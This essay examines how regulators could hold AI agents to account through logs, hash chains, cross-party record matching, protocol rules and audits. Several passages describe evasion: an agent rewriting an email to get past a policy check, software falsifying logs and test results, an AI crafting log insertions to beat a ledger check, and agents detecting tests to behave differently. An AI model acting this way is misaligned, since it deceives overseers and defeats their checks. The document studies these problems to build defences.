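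Kroehl makes the related point that owners of marketplaces and platforms can apply their admission rules as they like, out of public view. Kroehl proposes publishing enough tamper-evident data for anyone to check, by recomputing the results, whether an owner followed its own rules. That could expose favouritism, but a platform with unfair rules could still pass the test by following them. Senator Warner's bill would go further by sending its register and its reports of refused agents to a public agency.

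A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The law could require operators, not their users, to identify themselves, and only for actions above some level of risk. The operator would keep the customer's name private until an authority had legal grounds to ask for it. The duty could then cover a £3,800 payment but not a question about opening hours. But a fraudster's agent with a stolen password would still look like the customer.

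## Whether the records can be relied on

The third premise is that someone keeps a reliable record of an agent's dealings. An authority that knows who ran the refund agent still has to establish in June what the agent did in March, and it must rely almost entirely on logs that companies wrote for their own purposes. MCP and A2A give messages a common format, which makes logs easier to read, but a correctly formatted log can still omit or misstate the payment that matters.

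### What an audit needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three words that people often use interchangeably. Accountability means that someone can determine whether an agent followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditability is the system property that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing events from trustworthy evidence. An authority can order an audit at any time, but the system must already have been auditable when the events happened, because no analysis can recover a detail that left no trace.

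They divide auditability into five dimensions, each supplying one part of an auditor's verdict. They also propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure to accompany an agent system. The card has six questions, one for each dimension and one about what happens when logs are missing. The table shows a card filled in for the shop's refund agent, with invented answers.

| Dimension | Question on the card | Main measure | The shop's answer |
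|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Which relevant actions does the system record? | Share of actions in the record, and share of the necessary details that survive for each | Every refund call, with the time and order number |
| Lifecycle coverage | Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Share of phases in the record, and how much of the run the gaps hide | Calls and replies, but not retries or approvals |
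| Policy checkability | Which rules can a machine check from the record? | Share of rules that the record can decide | "One refund per order", but not "an employee approves large refunds" |
| Responsibility attribution | What chain of responsibility is available? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person or company that started them | The agent's account, but not who last changed its instructions |
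| Evidence integrity | What protects the record from changes? | A scale with four levels: nothing, append-only, hash-chained, signed | Nothing: administrators can edit the database |
| None (a stress test) | What happens when logs are missing? | None | The payment company may have its own records |

Suppose an investigator needs five details about each refund: the time, the order, the amount, the customer and any approval. The shop logged all 200 of last week's refunds but recorded only two of the five details, the time and the order number. If the shop's rule is that an employee must approve refunds above £100, the investigator can't tell from the log whether anyone broke it. Nian and colleagues prove a general result, which they admit is not deep, that when a rule depends on a field missing from every entry, the record isn't enough to determine whether the rule was broken, however many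 events it holds. The correct verdict is then "undecidable", and an authority that treated the missing information as a breach would be guessing.

Missing phases can mislead an investigator just as badly. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether it was an ordinary message or a successful attempt to get around the check.

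The framework covers only rules that a machine can apply to recorded fields. It doesn't cover a rule like "Refuse a refund only when the claim is invalid", because someone has to judge the claim. It also leaves the thresholds for acceptable scores to be set for each deployment and gives no guidance on choosing them, so an authority that adopted the framework would have to set them itself.

Nian and colleagues support their case with three studies. One scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects without running it and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. This is only indirect evidence about records, since insecure code can still keep good logs.

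Another study tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the operator's rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis also writes a signed record of every decision. It stopped all 48 attacks in the test and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the one to thirty seconds a model takes to respond.

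The last study tested a way to attribute text to agents when logs are lost. It hides a statistical signal in the text that agents generate, so an auditor with the right key can work out which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, it attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, though rival methods reached at most 4.2%. The method can help assign responsibility for a document, but it can't reconstruct a payment.

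All three studies used the researchers' own tools, and none included a complete audit of a working system. The Aegis result is probably the most useful to a regulator, because it weakens the objection that careful logging would make agents too slow. The studies provide little evidence of what commercial products record.

### Logs for engineers and evidence for investigators

Many companies already trace their agents with OpenTelemetry, the open standard that MCP's maintainers now recommend in place of the protocol's own logging feature. A trace is a tree with the agent's whole run at the top and, beneath it, a "span" for each model call or tool call that records its start time, duration and result. According to the AAIF's guide to observing agents, several open-source agent programs can export such traces, although the standard names for agents' spans were still experimental in mid-2026.

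A full trace of the kettle refund would be valuable evidence because it would show that the agent looked up the order before it paid, how long each step took and whether anything failed. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry, treats spans, traces and token counts as the empirical data for compliance. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) counters that such telemetry is necessary but not sufficient. It helps to reconstruct what ran, but doesn't establish that there is enough evidence about a particular decision to satisfy an authority.

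The second view is more convincing, because engineers and investigators need different things from a log. An engineer working out why refunds are slow needs a representative sample of recent ones and can ignore the customers' names. An investigator needs one particular refund, perhaps a year old, with the name, the amount and some assurance that nobody has changed the entry.

The AAIF advises engineers to remove sensitive data from traces as early as possible, and to capture the full text of prompts and replies only for failures, debugging and a sample of other runs. In its example span, a redaction notice replaces the tool's arguments. This is sensible for privacy and security. However, if the payment company did the same, its trace would show that the agent had called the refund tool but not how much it had asked for.

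Sampling causes an even bigger problem. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google's engineers used to track down delays across thousands of machines. Tracing every request increased the response time of a web-search cluster by 16.3%. Tracing one request in 1,024 had no measurable effect, so the first production version used that rate everywhere.

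Suppose the payment company samples at random at the same rate and handles a million refund calls in March:

- It keeps about 1,000,000 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 977 traces.
- If one of the million calls was an unauthorised payment, the chance that its trace is missing is 1,023 ÷ 1,024, or about 99.9%.
- If there were 1,000 unauthorised payments, the company would expect to have a trace of about one of them, and there is a 38% chance that it would have none.
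- If a software fault affected 1% of all calls, it would appear in about ten of the traces, which is enough for an engineer to notice it.

Sigelman and colleagues defend low sampling rates by arguing that any notable pattern in a busy service will occur thousands of times. This is true of software faults, but a fraud may happen only once. Even if Dapper had recorded the payment, it would have stored the operation's name but not the message's contents, unless a developer had chosen to add them. The engineers who used Dapper wanted traces kept for at least two weeks, which is far too short for a complaint that arrives in June.

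Google was already replacing the uniform rate with one that captured more of the traffic from quieter services. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes another option, tail sampling, in which the decision to keep a trace is made after the trace is complete. A company could use this to keep every trace that contains an error, but it would miss an unauthorised refund that went through without one. To catch such refunds, the company would have to keep every trace that contains a refund. OpenTelemetry also warns against sampling where regulation forbids a company to discard data, unless the company can send the unsampled data to cheap storage.

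The standard therefore doesn't prevent anyone from keeping complete records. The Aegis test suggests that speed is a weaker reason to sample agents than it was to sample web searches. Storage costs and privacy are still real concerns, but a company can deal with both by keeping a few fields about every payment and discarding most of the rest, provided it decides to do so before the payment takes place.

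### What a hash chain can and cannot reveal

A complete log is still poor evidence if its owner can edit it without being detected. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short digest, and each log entry includes a digest calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's digest.

Real digests are too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. It starts from zero and, for each refund, multiplies the previous digest by three, adds the refund amount and keeps the last two digits as the new digest.

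| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £38 | 3 × 0 + 38 = 38 | 38 |
| 2 | £12 | 3 × 38 + 12 = 126 | 26 |
| 3 | £75 | 3 × 26 + 75 = 153 | 53 |

If someone later changes the second refund to £90, its digest should be 04 instead of 26. Correcting that digest changes the third one too, from 53 to 87. Anyone who recalculates the chain can see that the stored numbers no longer fit. (In the toy version, a forger could change £12 to £112 and get the same digest. With a proper hash function, finding such a substitute is practically impossible.)

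The owner of the log can get around this by recalculating every digest after the change, which makes the chain consistent again. The owner can also delete the last entry, since the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genome designs, acknowledges both weaknesses in its own log. Someone else can detect both kinds of tampering by holding the latest digest and the number of entries. If the shop sent these two numbers (here, 53 and three) to an outside party every evening, it couldn't later rewrite that day's log without creating a mismatch. If it started doing this in June, the entries from March could still be unreliable, because the shop could already have altered them.

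These checks can't detect an event that was never logged. Suppose the agent pays a £500 refund between the second and third entries, and the shop's software doesn't record it. The digests are still 38, 26 and 53, so the chain passes every check and matches the outside copy. A digital signature has the same limitation, because it shows who vouched for the entries, not whether any are missing.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would detect false records. They added one to the log of a real coding agent, aider, and made the agent write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

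Logs can also be incomplete when no one has been dishonest. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model asks for several at once, the software rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that replies were missing from the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one model, either for this reason or for one other. Every entry in those records was true, and an operator could have given them to an authority in good faith.

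Reading records more carefully won't reliably reveal whether they have been altered. Dai and colleagues gave AI models 115 records that each contained one alteration, along with the 115 originals. The model that was best at telling them apart identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The researchers also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

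### Matching one party's records with another's

To find the missing £500 refund, an investigator needs a record that the shop didn't write. The payment company has one, because it moved the money. The investigator can match it to the shop's record by order number, or by a shared trace number if both companies stored it.

| Order | Shop's log | Payment company's record | What the difference may mean |
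|---|---|---|---|
| 20417 | £38 | £38 | Nothing: the records agree |
| 20433 | No entry | £500 | The shop's log left out a call, or someone else used the shop's account |
| 20458 | £75 | No entry | The call never arrived, the shop's entry is false, or the payment company lost its record |
| 20460 | £12 | £90 | One company's record is wrong |

The comparison has to run in both directions. An investigator who started from the shop's log and looked for each entry's counterpart would find the problems with orders 20458 and 20460 but miss order 20433, which isn't in that log. The comparison can narrow what may be thousands of transactions to four or five worth investigating, but a mismatch doesn't show who is at fault.

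Dai and colleagues measured how well such matching works for coding agents. They placed a program outside the agent's software to record every message to and from the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. They compared this record with the agent's own log. In 84 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, under rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records.

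They also asked an AI model that knew the rules to insert sentences the check would miss. It succeeded only by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the same record, which worked in all 35 attempts. They then made a one-line change to the check so that each sentence in the ledger could account for only one in the log, and the check caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

The source of the second record matters. In another experiment, the agent's software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the messages to the model contained the same false result as the log. The record of processes on the computer exposed the change in all 11 cases where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if the shop's software falsely reported to the model that a refund had gone through, the model developer's copy of the conversation would contain the same false report, and only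 the payment company's record would contradict it.

These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers ran the ledger themselves. A company that ran both the agent and the ledger could falsify the records of both. But the model's developer had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls, and they matched the ledger exactly. Such copies could help investigate wrongful refusals, which leave no record at the payment company to compare. The developer's copy, if it still exists, would contain the customer's complaint and the agent's answer. A screenshot on the customer's phone might also contain them.

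*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows what an auditor can conclude from records like these. Zhao, who also worked on *Auditable Agents*, imagines a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Before opening any logs, the auditor narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March under a particular version of the firm's policy. The auditor also names three records that different parties write: the agent's log, the log of the server that issues approvals, and the log of the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

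For one email, the agent's log records a click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The gateway shows that the email went out, but the approval server has no approval for it, and the server's log for the period is complete. This disproves the firm's claim, whatever the other records contain. In another case, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the gateway lists four. The auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account.

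One exception disproves the claim, but confirming it requires evidence that no email is missing from the log. Zhao proves this by imagining two versions of March with identical agent logs. In one, the agent also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. An auditor who reads only the agent's log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, and so can never safely conclude that the claim is true. The same applies to a shop's claim that an employee approved every large refund.

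*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the tool provider routinely record every call. After the payment company handled a refund, it would write a short receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, sign it with its own key and publish it in a public log. The shop couldn't forge the receipt because it doesn't have the payment company's key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time on a laptop.

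An authority would still need the owner's help to read the receipts, which contain digests of the request and the reply rather than the text. It could use them to confirm that a copy of a message is genuine, but not to recover a missing one. Figuera also acknowledges that an action involving no outside service produces no receipt, that a dishonest service can sign a false one, and that a public log might return ten of an owner's twenty receipts without any sign that the rest exist. No service had adopted the scheme when Figuera wrote the paper in May 2026. This may not matter much for payments, since payment companies already keep accounts of the money they move. Receipts would add more for tools that don't routinely keep such records, such as one that edits a customer's file.

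### What five protocols provide

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared the specifications of five protocols in June. To earn full marks for audit, a protocol had to produce tamper-evident logs from which someone could reconstruct a decision exactly. For human escalation, it had to define when and how a decision goes to a person with authority.

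| Protocol | Purpose | Audit | Human escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects agents to tools | Partial | Absent |
| A2A | Lets agents delegate tasks | Absent | Absent |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Structures agents' messages and negotiations | Absent | Absent |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routes messages between agents | Absent | Absent |
| ERC-8004 | Registers agents on the Ethereum blockchain | Partial | Absent |

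ERC-8004 received a partial mark because a blockchain keeps a tamper-evident history of whatever people put on it, not because anyone designed the protocol for audits. MCP received one for its structured replies to tool calls and for its sessions, which kept track of a connection. But Kang and Diponegoro assessed the November 2025 version, and the July 2026 revision removed sessions. It also standardised trace numbers, but these probably wouldn't make up for the loss under the same criteria, since A2A got no credit for an extension that adds similar numbers.

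MCP lets a server such as the payment company's ask for approval in the middle of a call. Kang and Diponegoro gave it no credit for this under human escalation, because nothing in the protocol determines when the company must ask or whether the person who answers has the authority to approve.

The criteria are demanding because Kang and Diponegoro designed them for groups of agents that make decisions together, and counted only what each specification contains, not what companies can build on top of it. HTTP would presumably fail the audit test too, yet banks keep good records of what happens on their websites. IBM's protocol had also merged into A2A ten months earlier, so it was hardly a separate option. But the comparison shows that a company can fully comply with any of these protocols and have no audit trail.

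### Who should require the logs

Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, blames MCP for part of this problem. Duraphe, a software engineer writing for an association of privacy professionals in September 2026, credits the July revision with giving companies central control over which systems their agents may use. But MCP has no built-in standard for logging, and most companies assume that they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it until an incident forces them to look. (The complaint that it also lacks a standard for tracing is a little too strong, given the new trace fields.)

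A logging rule in the protocol would give small operators adequate logs by default and give regulators the same fields in every log. If logging is optional, the operators with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to keep logs.

The AAIF says the July revision of MCP is meant to make the core protocol smaller and clearer. MCP's maintainers are phasing out the old logging feature, partly to save developers work.

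There are better reasons than convenience to keep audit rules out of the core protocol. The same protocol carries weather forecasts and payments, and a rule strict enough for payments would force people to keep needless records of everything else, some of it private. A protocol also can't enforce such a rule. A payment company can reject a request that lacks an amount, but it can't check whether the shop saved a copy of the request. Even a complete log of MCP messages would leave out the refusals and internal steps that never pass through MCP.

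Zhao describes a draft standard on agent identity, from an IETF working group, that requires tamper-evident audit records containing seven specified fields. The fields include the action that the agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a compliant log might record a refund without the amount. The requirements also apply only to those who choose to implement the draft.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work among the companies instead. Developers should build software that can record an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning. Operators should configure the logs, protect them from tampering and monitor them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep the records consistent across organisations. This duty is hard to assign when the shop's agent deals with the courier's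 agent over A2A, because neither company coordinates the other.

There is a stronger case for legally requiring operators and tool providers to keep records than for writing that duty into MCP. A law can vary its requirements with the risk, set a retention period and penalise companies that don't comply. The protocol can still help by standardising the fields that let two companies match their records, and an optional extension could do this for payments without burdening anyone else. But a general duty to keep logs isn't enough. Zhao points out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events but doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

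Zhao proposes official guidance asking each operator to name a second party to record each type of consequential action, and to compare the two sets of records routinely. The second record should contain only the fields needed for the comparison, to limit the intrusion on customers. For refunds, the payment company is the natural choice and already has most of the data. If an agent rewrites files on its operator's computers, there may be no outside party to name, and the operator would have to set up a separate system beyond the agent's control, as Dai and colleagues did.

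## What stays hidden in a proprietary system

The fourth premise is that a complete, unaltered record of the messages an agent exchanged over MCP or A2A, consistent across every company's logs, shows what the regulator has to judge. This holds for a rule that an agent must not spend more than its customer allowed, because the spending cap and the payment both appear in the messages. It fails for rules that depend on facts about the system that no message contains.

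### What a complete log omits

| Missing from the log | Who usually has it | What it could explain about the purchase of a kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model developer | A built-in leaning towards certain sellers |
| Training data | Model developer | Where the leaning came from, such as thousands of flattering reviews |
| Instructions | Operator | A sentence telling the agent to prefer one seller |
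| Memory | Operator or its platform supplier | A note that this customer rarely compares prices |
| Options considered and rejected | Operator, if its software keeps them | A cheaper kettle that the agent found and dropped |
| Operating metrics | Operator and developer | Whether the company tunes the agent for satisfied customers or for commission |

Logs record some rejected options. If the agent asked three shops for offers over MCP, the log contains all three replies. But an operator may search its own product index first, and an offer missing from that index never appears in any message.

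An agent's memory can be more revealing than the purchases it influences. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* warns that agents may store inferences about mood and stress, such as that someone spends more impulsively when their calendar is full. A seller would pay well for that information, but the shop's log would record only an order. New America puts much of the blame on MCP. This is a little unfair, because the protocol carries data between services but doesn't control what an operator keeps.

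Operating metrics are probably the hardest item to find, because a metric can shape an agent without anyone writing an instruction. Suppose the operator tests two versions of its agent every week and keeps the one that earns more commission. After a year, the agent may strongly favour sellers that pay commission, even though no employee asked for this and no document mentions it.

### Two agents with the same log

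Two shopping agents receive the same request for an electric kettle that costs at most £40 and arrives by Friday. Each asks three shops for offers and gets the same replies: £36 with delivery on Friday, £37 with delivery on Thursday, and £39 with delivery on Wednesday. Both buy the £37 kettle from a shop called Hartley's.

The first agent is instructed to balance price against speed. The second is given the same instruction, but is also told that Hartley's pays the operator £2 per sale and to choose Hartley's whenever its offer is close to the best. The two logs are identical except for times and reference numbers.

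Both purchases were within the customer's permission, and both customers got a reasonable kettle. But if agents have to act in their users' interests, as Senator Warner's bill would require, the second operator may well have broken the rule. An authority that reads only the logs must reach the same verdict on both. Better signatures or a longer retention period wouldn't change this, because the logs already contain everything they were supposed to.

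Reading the instructions would expose the arrangement with Hartley's, but it wouldn't show whether the arrangement changed the agent's choice for this customer. The second agent might have picked the £37 kettle anyway, as the first one did. To find out, someone would have to run the request again without the extra sentence, preferably many times.

### What many purchases can reveal

A large number of records can show a bias that a single record can't. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between Hartley's and one rival whose offers are equally good. A fair agent should pick each about half the time. How many choices would it take to notice that an agent picks Hartley's 55% of the time?

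The answer depends on how often the authority is willing to be wrong. By the usual convention, it accepts a 5% chance of flagging a fair agent and wants an 80% chance of catching the biased one. Statisticians represent these two requirements by the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of choices needed is then:

((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 0.05 at the end is the gap between 55% and 50%. With 780 choices, the authority would flag the agent if it picked Hartley's 418 times or more, or 362 times or fewer. Because the gap is squared, small preferences are much harder to detect than large ones:

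| How often the agent picks Hartley's | Comparable choices needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 47 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 51% | About 19,600 |

A popular agent might make 780 such choices in a morning, but they are hard to collect. Hartley's sees only the orders it won, and the rival sees requests for offers that didn't lead to a sale. The operator has the full set, but an authority that didn't trust the operator would have to combine records from many shops. It should also expect to wrongly flag about ten of every 200 fair agents it tests this way.

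The calculation also assumes that the offers are equally good, which they rarely are. If Hartley's usually delivers a day sooner, an honest agent might well choose it 55% of the time. The authority can adjust for delivery, price and customer ratings, but somebody has to put a price on a day's delay, and the operator may disagree with it.

Even a clear preference doesn't reveal its cause. The agent may favour Hartley's because of a payment, because the training data was full of praise for the shop, or because the software lists its offers first. Only the payment suggests that anyone intended the result. An average can also conceal a preference that applies to a few people. If the agent picks Hartley's 70% of the time for the one customer in ten whom its memory marks as careless about prices, and half the time for everyone else, the overall share is only 52%. Detecting such a small departure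 from an even split would take about 4,900 choices.

An authority can avoid most of the argument about whether offers are comparable by running its own tests. It would show the agent the same pair of offers twice, swapping the sellers' names the second time. If the agent chooses the same seller both times, the name must be affecting its choice. This test works well as long as the agent treats it like any other purchase.

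### The precedent of Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose secret engine software detected official emissions tests. American regulators tested new models in a laboratory, on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

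Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without seeing any of the code. In 2013 they drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and the two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

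The case supports both sides of the argument about access. Outsiders discovered the harm by measuring what the cars did on the road. But the official test had missed it for years because its conditions were predictable, and those road measurements alone couldn't show that anyone had planned it.

A test of a shopping agent could be just as easy to recognise, because the account would be new, with no purchase history, and the two offers would be suspiciously well matched. The operator's software could then switch to a cleaner set of instructions. An authority can make its test accounts more realistic, but it can also use protocol records to check how the agent behaves with real customers, much as a road test checks a car outside the laboratory. If the agent picks Hartley's 50% of the time in tests and 58% of the time in similar purchases by real customers, the operator needs to explain the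 difference. This comparison may be the most valuable use of message records when the system itself is closed.

### How much companies publish

Companies could disclose some of the information that the logs omit. Two regular surveys measure how much they disclose, one covering models and the other agents.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, worth one point each. Several indicators matter for agents, such as those covering the default instructions, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, and the agent protocols it supports. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

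Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, even though they release their models' weights.

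The average score had been 58 in 2024, and the researchers announced the new results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The two years are hard to compare because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several indicators stricter. But some of the decline was real. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. The scores describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, all of which are now old.

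The AI Agent Index that Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026 records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, as of the end of 2025. It gives no overall score. The researchers used public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents' behaviour. They found that 23 of the agents are fully closed products, while the other seven publish the software around the model. They also found that 20 of the 30 support MCP, so at least 13 of the fully closed products must support it.

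Information about safety was particularly scarce. Across eight safety topics for 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries were empty. An empty entry means the researchers found no public information; the company may still have done testing. Developers published a safety document about the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four agents, and they disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25. Ten agents provided detailed records of their actions along with the model's visible reasoning, and six provided only a summary of the reasoning. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four gave substantive comments.

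Both surveys measure what companies disclose, not how they behave. A company can earn a point in the model index for clearly describing a poor practice, or for admitting that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. The operator of the second shopping agent could publish many pages about its safety tests without mentioning Hartley's.

### Grades of access

If companies don't publish enough, an auditor can examine the system privately, but the access the company gives limits what the auditor can conclude. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access, which the table applies to the second shopping agent.

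| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own queries | The agent prefers Hartley's in the cases tried | It can't rule out a preference in other cases |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the agent came to choosing another shop | The company decides which signals to provide |
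| White-box | The weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain the model | Whether the model itself leans towards Hartley's | Methods for interpreting models are immature |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Someone told the agent to favour Hartley's | The auditor has to get the right documents |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none, because nobody can try every possible input. Because these tests cover the system as a whole, an auditor also can't tell whether the model behaves well or a filter is catching its bad answers. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, which is essentially what Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

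With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently by calculating which changes to an input would push the model hardest towards a bad answer, rather than guessing. Casper and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only look for flattery in conversations. If a white-box auditor finds that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot isn't adapting to their politics than a lack of flattery in the conversations would be. However, such techniques were still developing when the paper came out, and an auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong way.

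Companies mainly object that auditors could leak the model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can analyze the model on the developer's servers without being able to copy its weights, or work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box access than the method's reputation might suggest. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the method works on any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and suits AI systems because they are easy to query repeatedly. It also maintains that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the system can't recognise the test and the company deploys the version it submitted. Both papers accept black-box testing as a starting point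 but differ on how often an auditor needs deeper access.

More access to the model would not help much with the second shopping agent. Both agents could run on the same model, and an auditor could study its weights for a year without finding any trace of Hartley's, because the instruction is in the operator's software and the reason for it is in a contract. Outside-the-box access takes far fewer resources than white-box access, and only outside-the-box access would show the operator's intent.

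### Audits of companies and auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of the most advanced AI developers. The audits would examine whole companies rather than single models. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

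| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample |
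| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, and any internal record | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was in use, in a few early cases such as METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They thought the top two levels might become feasible in 2027 if investment started quickly. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, though they are frank about how little the lower levels can prove.

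They favor looking at the whole company because an audit can be correct about one system and misleading about the rest. A developer may submit its safest product while a riskier version runs internally or at one large customer. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help carry it out as part of an agent that splits the task into many innocent-looking steps.

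The proposal covers developers, not the many companies that build products on their models. It would exclude the operator of the shopping agent, which might not earn £300,000 in a year. Yet Brundage and colleagues also say that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has audited the model it uses. Staufer and colleagues describe the same split at HubSpot, which lets business customers build their own agents but can't foresee every use of them. Those customers can't inspect the model. An authority may therefore need audits of both the model and the company that builds on it to understand an agent.

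Auditors can also fail in the same way as the system they are checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor's AI tools share with the system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the overall grade. An audit therefore gets a 0 if the auditor uses the same model and setup as the agent, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

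An authority that used AI to read millions of logs would probably choose a model from one of the three families behind most agents, so a trick that fooled the agent might also fool the model reviewing its logs. Adding more AI reviewers helps less when their mistakes are correlated. If the correlation is *ρ*, *n* reviewers are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44.

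They also calculate that an internal audit team using ordinary logs and a second agent from the same family would catch and report 5.9% of the faults that leave a trace in those logs. This figure follows from assumptions, mainly that the two agents share 90% of their blind spots and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible assumptions give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. The grading is more useful than the percentages, because an authority can ask about all three scales before it relies on an audit.

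### Proving that the audited system is the one in use

An authority learns little from an audit about what customers are buying if the operator runs a different system the next day. The change need not be deliberate. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the instructions, filters, tools or memory around an unchanged model. An operator may also send some users' requests to a different model, or do so only at busy times. A developer may serve customers a compressed version of its model to save money, which is why Wan and colleagues include disclosure of compression among their indicators.

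At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures. They could put the same questions to the audited model and the public one many times and check whether the answers have the same distribution. If the distributions clearly differ, the systems are different. If they match, the model is probably the same, but its instructions may not be. A sentence about Hartley's in the instructions would not affect answers about chemistry or French grammar, so the auditor would have to ask about kettles to notice it.

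Hardware can provide stronger evidence. In remote attestation, a special chip computes a digest of the software it loads and signs the digest with a built-in key. An auditor can then compare it with a digest computed from the audited version. Ghanem and Al-Bander require such evidence for their top grade. They also require auditors to check the rules and safeguards the system has actually loaded, because a software package can silently load fewer rules while keeping the same name and version number.

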